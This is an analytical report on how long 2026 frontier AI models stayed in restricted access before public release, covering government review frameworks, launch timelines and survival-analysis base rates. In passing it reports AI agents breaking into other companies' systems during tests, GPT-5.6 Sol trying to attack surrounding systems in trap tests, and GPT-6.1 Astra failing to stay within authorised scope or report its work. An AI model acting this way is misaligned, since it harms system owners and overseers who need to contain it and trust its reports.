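OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day some organisations got Mythos 5 back. The series consists of a flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. There were about 20 partners. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI made the series generally available on 9 July, so the release interval was 13 days.

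Accounts differ on whether the government approved the customers. The White House says the government approved nothing. OpenAI's post is compatible with this, since it says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But according to Ghaffary and Eastland, Altman told the public that the administration had approved the partners, and the Associated Press also described them as approved. The most detailed account, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), reports that OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. In a process like that, officials could keep a customer out without signing any approvals. OpenAI had good reason to follow their advice, because the Commerce Department had restricted a rival's models two weeks earlier.

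The company accepted the preview as a short-term step towards general release "in the coming weeks", but didn't want the arrangement to become the long-term default. It said the process kept the best tools from the developers, businesses, security defenders and foreign partners who needed them.

OpenAI also used the preview to test its safeguards. The system could pause an answer that a classifier had flagged as risky while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether this disrupted ordinary work. The company had already used more than 700,000 processor-hours on automated attempts to break the safeguards. Roytburg and Nolan reported that human testers would continue for another two weeks after 26 June, which would have been until 10 July. The model was released on 9 July.

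That makes it hard to tell how much the government's request delayed the public release. Without it, OpenAI might have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, in which case the request delayed public access by 13 days. Or OpenAI might have finished the human testing first and launched in July with no preview, in which case the request caused no delay and gave about 20 customers access two weeks earlier. OpenAI's complaint about keeping tools from users fits the first possibility better, while its explanation for a phased release, that tests couldn't capture every way people might use or combine the model, fits the second. In either case, the recorded interval would have been zero without the request, so the request accounts for the 13 days in the record even if it didn't change the public release date.

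The wait was far shorter than the 63 days for a public Mythos-class model, most likely because OpenAI had its filters in place on the first day of the preview, while Anthropic was still building its own in April. OpenAI also judged that Sol was below the "Critical" level of cyber danger in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

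The 13-day interval is for a version with safeguards. The version the selected customers used also had safeguards, which OpenAI planned to adjust during the preview. As with other hosted models, outsiders can't check whether the weights stayed the same.

### The framework since August

GPT-5.6 went through an improvised process because the agencies had not yet written the framework that Trump had ordered. They finished it by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according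 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Officials from several agencies carry out the 30-day review, during which the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed records of who uses it. Many companies with less advanced models will probably not take part.

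The framework leaves out open models, those whose weights the developer publishes. This is odd from a security standpoint, because nobody can withdraw published weights, while Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within hours. The officials may have judged that closed models had the strongest cyber abilities for now, or that a voluntary review would do little about weights that foreign developers publish. If an open model matched the closed models' cyber abilities, its developer could release it without any review under this framework.

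Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Late testing gives a better idea of what the public will get, since the developer has less time to change the model afterwards. It is also more likely to delay the launch, because a developer can keep training and adjusting an early version while evaluators study a copy, but has much less work left to do on a finished one.

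In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, so it may have changed the length of testing very little. Outsiders may find this harder to check than before. The Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI was told to pause its public reports on model reviews while the agencies implemented the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Google was among the companies that gave the government a model before release that summer.

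The administration's later steps dealt more with companies' internal controls than with release dates. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a lighter approach than the June order. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

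In early December, the White House and the signatories set deadlines under the accord. The companies are to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these deadlines requires companies to wait before releasing a model. The 30-day limit in the June order is still the most useful published figure for forecasters, although it applies only to the government's review before partners get access.

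### Who should choose the first users

Officials wanted to keep advanced cyber abilities away from criminals and hostile states, and the order also aims to give operators of critical infrastructure early access to them. There is a reasonable case for involving the government, because intelligence agencies may know things the developer doesn't, such as that a prospective customer is compromised or that attackers are targeting a particular industry. Anthropic had itself restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair software first. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for alarming Washington about Mythos but accepted that there was "some truth" in the warning about the model's cyber abilities.

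The security concern became more pressing in July and August, when OpenAI, Anthropic and then Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). These incidents are a strong argument for government interest in how companies test and contain their models, but a much weaker one for the government choosing customers, because they happened during the companies' own tests and involved no customers.

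Altman made a similar distinction between testing models and choosing who can use them. Extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", he wrote, according to CNA, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". His company has a commercial interest in selling to whomever it wants, but the objection also has some force on security grounds. If only about 20 organisations can use a model that finds and repairs software flaws, all other defenders, including those abroad, have to wait. It was also unclear in August whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the framework.

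Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the procedure and wanted a law that made the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued that treating every narrow weakness as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. Stamos criticised the order against Fable 5 more harshly, saying that almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for it and that holding back American companies made no sense for an administration that wanted to beat China in AI.

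Outside experts worried most about unwritten rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was using existing legal powers to create a "backdoor licensing regime," Roytburg and Nolan reported. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, also saw an informal licensing system without consistent rules. With no published criteria and no appeal, a rejected company can't find out whether officials considered it a security risk or disliked it. Anthropic, for example, was suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk when the Commerce Department restricted its models. That doesn't show that the restriction was retaliation, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when the government's reasoning is secret.

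Keeping the August framework private made the problem worse. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally favours less regulation, complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria or the names of the trusted partners. Nolan reported that critics worried Washington might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. Partners that receive a strong model weeks early can use it to improve their own products, so being on the list has commercial as well as security value.

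The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published cyber benchmark would show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But these reasons apply only to the test questions and perhaps the threshold. The government could still publish the conditions for becoming a trusted partner, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Anthropic publishes some of this for its own Cyber Verification Program.

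Developers aren't neutral either when they choose who gets access. Many of DALL-E 2's first outside users were friends of OpenAI. A developer can favour large customers, investors or researchers who are unlikely to criticise it, and it doesn't have to explain a refusal. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed in May 2022 that a review board should decide instead. Such a board could publish its criteria and hear appeals, which would answer much of the criticism of both the government and the companies. But someone would have to appoint and pay its members, and they would need access to classified test results to judge the most dangerous models. A board that took a month to consider applications would also have lengthened GPT-5.6's restricted period, although it would have had plenty of time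 with Mythos.

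## Phased, direct and cancelled launches from September to November 2026

Restricted periods became shorter after GPT-5.6, and several models had none. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations one day before it began releasing the model to paying subscribers. Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to cyber defenders and other early users for 13 days. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing their strongest public models to all paying customers at once. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

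| Model | First announced outside access | Public release in 2026 | Release interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, selected organisations | 4 September | 1 day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, cyber defenders | 13 October | 13 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | None | Not in the count |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October, cyber defenders | 10 November | About 10–20 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Same day as the public | 9 November | Direct launch |
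| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Same day as the public | 12 November | Direct launch |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Same day as the public | 17 November | Direct launch |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Same day as the public | 18 November | Direct launch |

The Gemini release dates come from a roundup by TecAdmin (2026), a technical site that took its dates from the developers' announcements and model pages.

### GPT-6 Astra: four weeks of security work, one day of restricted access

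OpenAI first warned the public about Astra on 7 August, when it had not announced any outside access. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had come to this view the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said it would have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

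OpenAI was also worried about what its models might do without a malicious user. That summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, during a cyber test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave the incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons for stronger safeguards. After the incident, the company had paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks.

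OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first OpenAI had given any model. In tests led by experts, Astra had built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI also declared the safeguards good enough for release. On OpenAI's own test set of requests for forbidden cyber help, Astra itself refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps in a simulated test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

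These results help explain why OpenAI was ready to launch, but the company designed and ran the tests itself, and the tests can't show how Astra would behave with millions of users. OpenAI gave forecasters little help with the date. On 1 September it said the broadly available version was coming soon but declined to be more specific, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Subscribers began to get it three days later.

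On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described them as members of Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber defence. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) named the design company Canva among the early users, so the group apparently included more than security firms. That day's entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) stated that Astra was "not yet generally available".

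Paying users started to get GPT-6 Astra on 4 September. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, wrote that day that the rollout had reached Plus subscribers. GitHub (2026) made Astra available in Copilot the same day to customers on four of its paid plans, and told those who did not see it yet to check back soon. Some people therefore waited longer than the one day in the table.

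The date for API customers is less certain. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists Astra as released in the API on 3 September. But in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised API access only in the following days, and Willison (2026) quoted the same promise on launch day in *GPT-6 Astra*. If ordinary developers could use Astra on 3 September, the interval was zero. However, the changelog may give the announcement date, with access following a little later.

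Plus subscribers could also easily have missed the release, because they got Astra in Codex and in Work, ChatGPT's agent for longer jobs, but not in the ordinary chat window. There, OpenAI called it GPT-6 Pro and offered it only on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Sam Altman called the rollout "messy". OpenAI probably expected the wait to be short, since it compensated paying users with one extra usage reset for each day they went without Astra, counting from 3 September.

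Announcements can also overstate how widely available a model is. GitHub called Astra "generally available" while the rollout was still under way. On 8 September, OpenAI used the same phrase in its changelog for GPT-Rosalind, its biology model. Only organisations approved for the trusted access programme could use GPT-Rosalind, so it was still restricted by the default definition.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the launch was staged partly because Astra is a very large model and computing capacity was limited. Capacity may explain the days after 3 September, but security work mainly explains the weeks before. The first Plus subscribers got access 28 days after the warning of 7 August. The first 27 of those days fall outside the interval, which started on 3 September, because in August OpenAI had announced only a plan for outside testing.

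OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders can't calculate how long the delay was without an original release date.

At launch, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions, so the one-day interval applies to a safeguarded version. OpenAI planned for users with Daybreak Blue access to get those functions next. Daybreak Blue is the level of its Daybreak programme for most defensive work, such as finding flaws, studying malware and checking repairs. A higher level, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval and includes models trained for tasks such as simulated attacks. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI added to its API on 5 November, also requires Daybreak access. OpenAI's published test results for cyber attacks measure Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate what an ordinary subscriber got on 4 September.

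### Gemini 4 Argon: 13 days with defenders

Google introduced its partner programme before it announced Argon. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program on 2 September as limited access for governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists healthcare and telecommunications providers as examples of participants, and describes the aim as helping defenders prepare before new threats arrive. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had the same aim, but Anthropic announced it on the same day as Mythos Preview.

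Google released Argon to trusted defenders in the programme on 30 September. It said wider access would follow "as soon as possible", starting with paying API customers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, but gave no date (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to unreleased models.

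The defenders and Google's own teams used Argon without cyber filters. The security company Wiz used it to find a critical flaw in software that hospitals worldwide rely on. The flaw was exposing personal data, and Google said earlier frontier models had missed it. This is some evidence that the head start was useful, though it is a single example that Google chose.

Google also used feedback from the early users to refine its safeguards before the public launch. People who work without filters can help a developer decide what to block by showing how a model could help an attacker. But their work doesn't reveal how often the filters will interrupt ordinary customers, which Anthropic could study when it tried its blocks on Opus 4.7. Thirteen days is also little time to collect reports, retrain a filter and test it again. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon by 30 September,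 so Google had probably done most of the safety work by then and used the restricted period as a final check.

It is hard to tell how much of the 13-day delay was due to the government's review and how much to the defenders' work. Under the June executive order, the government gets access to a model before partners do. If Google followed that sequence, the review was over by 30 September and caused none of the delay. But Google said its participation was continuing as it gradually expanded access, so the review may have overlapped with the defenders' work. Google did not attribute the opening date to the end of a review.

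Digital Trends reported the opening two weeks after the announcement. Argon became available worldwide through the paid API, and in the Gemini app to subscribers on the AI Ultra and cheaper AI Pro plans. This made it public by the default definition. Google had not named Pro subscribers among the first groups, so the opening was somewhat wider than it had promised.

Free users were still excluded, and for them the answer depends on what they were waiting for.

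| What counts as the release for a free user | First day | Days from 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Argon itself in the Gemini app | None by 18 November, when Neon replaced it for subscribers | No end date |
| Any Gemini 4 model | 12 November (Hydrogen) | 43 |

Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's announcements, lists Hydrogen as available to everyone in the Gemini app and in Google Search. Hydrogen is Google's fast everyday model, so it would count under the "successor of equal ability" reading only if it matched Argon on the tasks that mattered to the user. Argon was the subscribers' model in the app for 36 days. When developers replace models this quickly, a free user may never get the model that was announced.

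### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled before anyone outside was known to have it

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The company said the model had not been good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done (Bloomberg, 2026).

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it was much better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its successor failed in that same respect. A developer can reuse existing filters with a new version, but it has to retest a newly trained model's behaviour, because the previous version's good results don't guarantee that the next one will pass.

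No public evidence shows that outsiders had used GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's changelog from September to early November lists two other GPT-6.1 models, Sol and Terra, but not Astra. OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* for late October and early November doesn't list it either, and Bloomberg mentioned no outside users. A government institute or a customer may still have tested it confidentially, but unannounced access doesn't start the interval.

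GPT-6.1 Astra therefore has no start date and can't enter the record, even as a censored case. Giving it a start date in late September would wrongly imply that selected users already had access to the cancelled model.

For someone who asked in mid-September whether OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of October, however, the cancellation decided the answer. At that point three things could still happen: a direct launch, a restricted period first, or no launch at all. Suppose a forecaster gave these probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%, and thought that a direct launch would certainly meet the deadline while a restricted model had an 80% chance of opening in time. (All of these figures are invented.) The probability of a public release by the deadline is then

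0.50 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.78.

If the forecaster had looked only at models that reached outsiders, the 15% would have dropped out and the answer would have been 0.78 ÷ 0.85, or about 92%. A list of launched models leaves out cancellations, so it makes a model that is still inside the company look more likely to launch than it is. Like GPT-6.1 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro ran into trouble in 2026. Kanchwala reported that investors had been worried about the delayed model before Argon came out.

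The name used in the question also mattered. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A question about "GPT-6.1" with no further detail could have resolved yes in September, even though OpenAI never released the strongest GPT-6.1 model.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. It also reported that OpenAI had paused training for its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. Either the work on safeguards or the training pause could have determined the November date. It is also unclear how much of GPT-6.1 Astra was carried over into GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who wanted an improved Astra under any name had to wait until 17 November, but a contract on the release of GPT-6.1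 Astra would still have been unresolved or lost.

### The direct launches of November

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November. Claude Fable 5.2 opened to the public on 9 November, the same day that approved users got Mythos 5.2. TecAdmin reported no earlier access for partners or governments to Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2, Hydrogen or Neon, and Bloomberg reported none for GPT-6.2. If governments or a few customers did have earlier access, nobody announced it, so these models count as public from the first day.

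Gemini 4 Carbon is the exception among the November models. Google described it as its most capable reasoning model and gave cyber defenders a preview in late October. On 10 November, Google released it to paying API customers and to Ultra subscribers in the Gemini app. TecAdmin does not give an exact start date for the preview. If "late October" means 21 to 31 October, the interval between preview and release was 10 to 20 days, similar to Argon's.

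A model's cyber danger rating did not determine whether it had a restricted period. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol directly, although it rated both Critical, the level that had led to weeks of extra work on GPT-6 Astra. It had already built the monitoring and filters for a Critical model, and it tightened the safeguards for GPT-6.2, accepting that they would block some legitimate security research. Anthropic had made a similar choice in June, when it released Fable 5 with filters it considered too broad. Capacity was probably also less of a problem, since OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra and described it as more efficient.

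Developers may restrict the first model at a new level of ability, then release later models of similar ability directly, which would explain most of these launches. Anthropic took 63 days to get from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 and released the next two Fables with no wait. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages and GPT-6.2 directly. Google gave defenders a preview of Carbon, then launched Neon eight days after Carbon's release, claiming that Neon nearly matched Carbon's quality. If this explanation is right, a forecaster should expect a wait when a developer reports a large jump in dangerous abilities, and little or none for an ordinary update.

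But this explanation was fitted to a handful of launches after they happened. Google may preview whichever model it considers its flagship, which would explain Argon and Carbon equally well. GPT-6.1 Astra was a modest update and still failed its tests. A developer that skips the restricted period can still release a model late, since the whole delay can happen inside the company, out of public view.

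Competition could also have influenced the dates. Bloomberg pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, but that may be a coincidence in such a crowded month.

### Why restricted models need their own base rate

Of the eight models in the opening table that reached the public, three had an announced restricted period and five did not. The average wait depends mostly on whether it includes the direct launches.

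| Set of cases | Models | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| All eight public launches | 8 | About 3–4 days |
| Only those with a restricted period | 3 | About 8–11 days |

Both averages are correct, and the ranges come only from the uncertainty about Carbon's start. The average for all eight applies before the announcement, when nobody outside the developer knows whether the model will start out restricted. Even then it is incomplete, because the eight don't include GPT-6.1 Astra. The average for the three applies once a developer has said that only selected users have the model. One of those three, GPT-6 Astra, had an interval of only one day, so it was no longer a useful comparison by the fifth day of the wait for Argon.

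Three cases are far too few for a reliable average, and publicity affects which ones get counted. On 17 November, for example, Google stopped requiring individual approval for AlphaGenome, a model for studying DNA, and announced the change in a few lines of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). AlphaGenome isn't a general-purpose frontier model, so it doesn't belong in this comparison, but restrictions on better-known models can end just as quietly. A forecaster who relies on news coverage may record when a restriction started and miss the day it ended, which would make the wait look longer than it was.

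## Calculating the base rates

A forecaster can start estimating when a restricted model will be released to the public by looking at how long earlier models took. The forecaster must calculate this base rate from individual cases, because nobody appears to have published a dataset of release intervals.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, comes closest. GovAI collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compared the dates on which the models reached the United States, the EU and the UK. It found that the companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. For a model that starts out restricted, such a delay begins only after the release interval has ended. But the dataset gives some idea of how rare restricted starts have been. Nine of the cases listed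 below are language models that one of those four companies restricted before June 2026, which is about 2% of 375. Even if the list misses another nine, the share is below 5%.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases of model weights. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, and the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. The developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss published theirs on the day of the announcement, so the median delay is zero days. Commey warns that five cases can't show how common each pattern is, and recommends recording four dates for every model: announcement, hosted availability, availability of the weights, and the day a particular group of users can run it. The separate dates matter for Kimi K3, which was never restricted by the default definition because anyone could use it as a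 hosted model from the first day.

### The cases up to 30 November 2026

A plus sign marks a wait that had not ended at the last date for which there is good evidence.

| Model | Start | End | Days | What counts as the release | Main cause of the wait | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion (weights) | 1–5 May 2019 | 5 Nov 2019 | 184–188 | Same weights | OpenAI's staged plan | Released |
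| Stable Diffusion (weights) | 10 Aug 2022 | 22 Aug 2022 | 12 | Same weights, removable filter | Short planned trial | Released |
| LLaMA (weights) | 24 Feb 2023 | 18 Jul 2023 | 144 | Successor, Llama 2 | Work on the successor | Replaced |
| GPT-3 API | 11 Jun 2020 | 18 Nov 2021 | 525 | Safeguarded version | Safeguards | Released |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 Jun 2021 | 21 Jun 2022 | 357 | Same product, developed further | Unfinished product, capacity | Released |
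| DALL-E 2 | 6 Apr 2022 | 28 Sep 2022 | 175 | Safeguarded version | Filters, cost of serving users | Released |
| GPT-4 image input | 14 Mar 2023 | 25 Sep 2023 | 195 | Safeguarded version | Filters | Released |
| Gemini Ultra | 6 Dec 2023 | 8 Feb 2024 | 64 | Safeguarded version | Safety tests, further training | Released |
| Sora | 15 Feb 2024 | 9 Dec 2024 | 298 | Successor, Sora Turbo | Unfinished product | Released |
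| Voice Engine | 29 Mar 2024 | None | 642+ | Open voice copying | Risk of impersonation | Restricted at end of 2025 |
| o3 | 20 Dec 2024 | 16 Apr 2025 | 117 | Same name, different model | Unfinished product | Released |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 18 Nov 2025 | 4 Dec 2025 | 16 | Same name | Safety tests | Released |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | 9 Jun 2026 | 63 | Safeguarded successor, Fable 5 | Filters | Released |
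| GPT-5.6 | 26 Jun 2026 | 9 Jul 2026 | 13 | Safeguarded version | Government request | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 4 Sep 2026 | 1 | Safeguarded version | Capacity | Released |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 Sep 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 | 13 | Safeguarded version | Head start for defenders | Released |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 21–31 Oct 2026 | 10 Nov 2026 | 10–20 | Same name | Head start for defenders | Released |
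| Mythos with fewer safeguards | 7 Apr 2026 | None | 237+ | Open access to any such version | Risk of misuse | Restricted |
| GPT-Rosalind | 16 Apr 2026 | None | 145+ | Open access | Risk of misuse | Restricted on 8 September |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 Nov 2026 | None | 25+ | Open access | Risk of misuse | Restricted |

The causes are judgements, since several often operated together. Mythos appears twice because its filtered successor became publicly available while the less filtered versions stayed restricted. Each calculation should use only one of the Mythos rows.

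GPT-Rosalind's start date comes from Ostrovsky (2026), *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*. In the table, we assume GPT-6 Cyber was still restricted at the end of November because CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend it only to other approved customers over the following weeks. The table omits GPT-5.4-Cyber because its exact start date and current status are uncertain.

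Small errors in the dates matter much more for the recent cases because the intervals are shorter. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, for example, put Argon's first release to defenders in October, but Google had released it on 30 September. Counting from 1 October shortens the wait by a day, or 8%, while the same mistake would change GPT-3's interval by 0.2%. Astra's one-day interval could be zero if API customers got the model on 3 September. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, supports 4 September as the day Business and Pro subscribers began to get it.

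### Medians by class

The median is the middle value when the waits are sorted by length. It is more useful than the mean here because one long wait can greatly raise the mean of a short list. The mean for 2026 is 20 to 22 days with Mythos Preview and 9 to 12 days without it.

| Class | Completed waits | Range in days | Median of completed waits | Median with Voice Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, counting Llama 2 as LLaMA's release | 3 | 12–188 | 144 | – |
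| Hosted, 2020–2025 | 8 | 16–525 | 185 | 195 |
| Hosted, 2026 | 5 | 1–63 | 13 | – |
| All hosted | 13 | 1–525 | 64 | 90.5 |

Carbon's uncertain start date doesn't affect any of these medians. Leaving out Astra would also make little difference, since the 2026 median would then be between 13 and 16.5 days.

The combined median for hosted models is a poor forecast for any one model. The longest wait in 2026 was 63 days, and Deep Think was the only model from the earlier period to open in less than 64 days. The combined median therefore falls between the waits typical of each period, and it depends mostly on how many models from each period are on the list.

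The median wait for weights is LLaMA's 144 days, if Llama 2 counts as LLaMA's release. If it doesn't, only two completed waits remain, of 12 and about 186 days, and there is no reason to expect the next one to fall halfway between them.

### Models that were still restricted

Voice Engine is a censored case, and entering its wait as 642 days would invent a release. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each case for as long as someone was observing it. The formula is

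S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n).

S(t) is the estimated share of models still restricted after t days. The product has one factor for each day up to t on which at least one model opened. For each of those days, d is the number of models that opened and n is the number still restricted and under observation just before.

The table below applies it to the 14 hosted models from GPT-3 to Carbon, for a forecaster who wants Mythos with fewer safeguards. The table therefore uses 237+ days for Mythos instead of Fable 5's 63. For Carbon, it uses 15 days, the middle of its range.

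| Day | What happened | n | d | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Astra opened | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 92.9% |
| 13 | GPT-5.6 and Argon opened | 13 | 2 | 11/13 | 78.6% |
| 15 | Carbon opened | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 71.4% |
| 16 | Deep Think opened | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 64.3% |
| 64 | Gemini Ultra opened | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 57.1% |
| 117 | o3 opened | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 50.0% |
| 175 | DALL-E 2 opened | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 42.9% |
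| 195 | GPT-4 image input opened | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 35.7% |
| 237 | Observation of Mythos ended | 5 | 0 | 1 | 35.7% |
| 298 | Sora opened | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 26.8% |
| 357 | Copilot opened | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 17.9% |
| 525 | GPT-3 opened | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 8.9% |
| 642 | Observation of Voice Engine ended | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8.9% |

Up to day 195, each release lowers the curve by one fourteenth. Mythos leaves the count on day 237, still restricted. This doesn't lower the curve, but each later release lowers it by more because fewer models remain in the count. After Sora's release, the estimated share still restricted is 26.8%. It would be 16.7% (2 of 12) if both Mythos and Voice Engine were left out, and 28.6% (4 of 14) if Mythos were assumed to stay restricted beyond day 298.

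The next table compares this curve with two others that count Fable 5 as the release of Mythos Preview.

| Share still restricted | Completed waits only | With Voice Engine | With Voice Engine and less filtered Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| After 90 days | 46% | 50% | 57% |
| After 180 days | 31% | 36% | 43% |
| After 365 days | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| First day with half or fewer still restricted | 64 | 64 | 117 |

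Adding Voice Engine hardly changes the curve in the first few months, but keeps it from reaching zero. Changing only the reading for Mythos moves the halfway point from 64 days to 117. Every curve is very uncertain after day 298, because from then on it depends on the dates of just two releases, Copilot's and GPT-3's.

The method also assumes that a censored model is as likely to be released as the others that have waited as long, which is doubtful for both censored models. OpenAI never promised to open Voice Engine, and Anthropic set up a standing programme to vet Mythos users, whereas GitHub was preparing to sell Copilot. The curve therefore probably overstates the chance that a long-restricted model will be released.

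### Replacement and abandonment

A restricted period can end when the developer releases the model, replaces it with a successor, or abandons it. Statisticians call these competing outcomes because each makes the others impossible or very unlikely.

A forecaster who records a replaced model as "not yet released" can overestimate the chance of release. Of the three sets of weights, Stable Diffusion opened after 12 days, Meta replaced LLaMA after 144, and GPT-2 opened after about 186. The curve falls to 2/3 on day 12. If the forecaster treats LLaMA as censored on day 144, GPT-2 is the only model left under observation on day 186, so its release multiplies the curve by 1 − 1/1, which is zero. The estimated chance of release within 186 days is then 100%, although Meta never opened LLaMA.

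The correct calculation adds up each outcome separately:

I(t) = Σ S(just before) × d/n.

Here d counts only the outcome of interest, while S falls whenever any outcome occurs.

| Day | Outcome | S just before | d/n | Added to release | Added to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Stable Diffusion released | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 144 | LLaMA replaced | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 186 | GPT-2 released | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0 |

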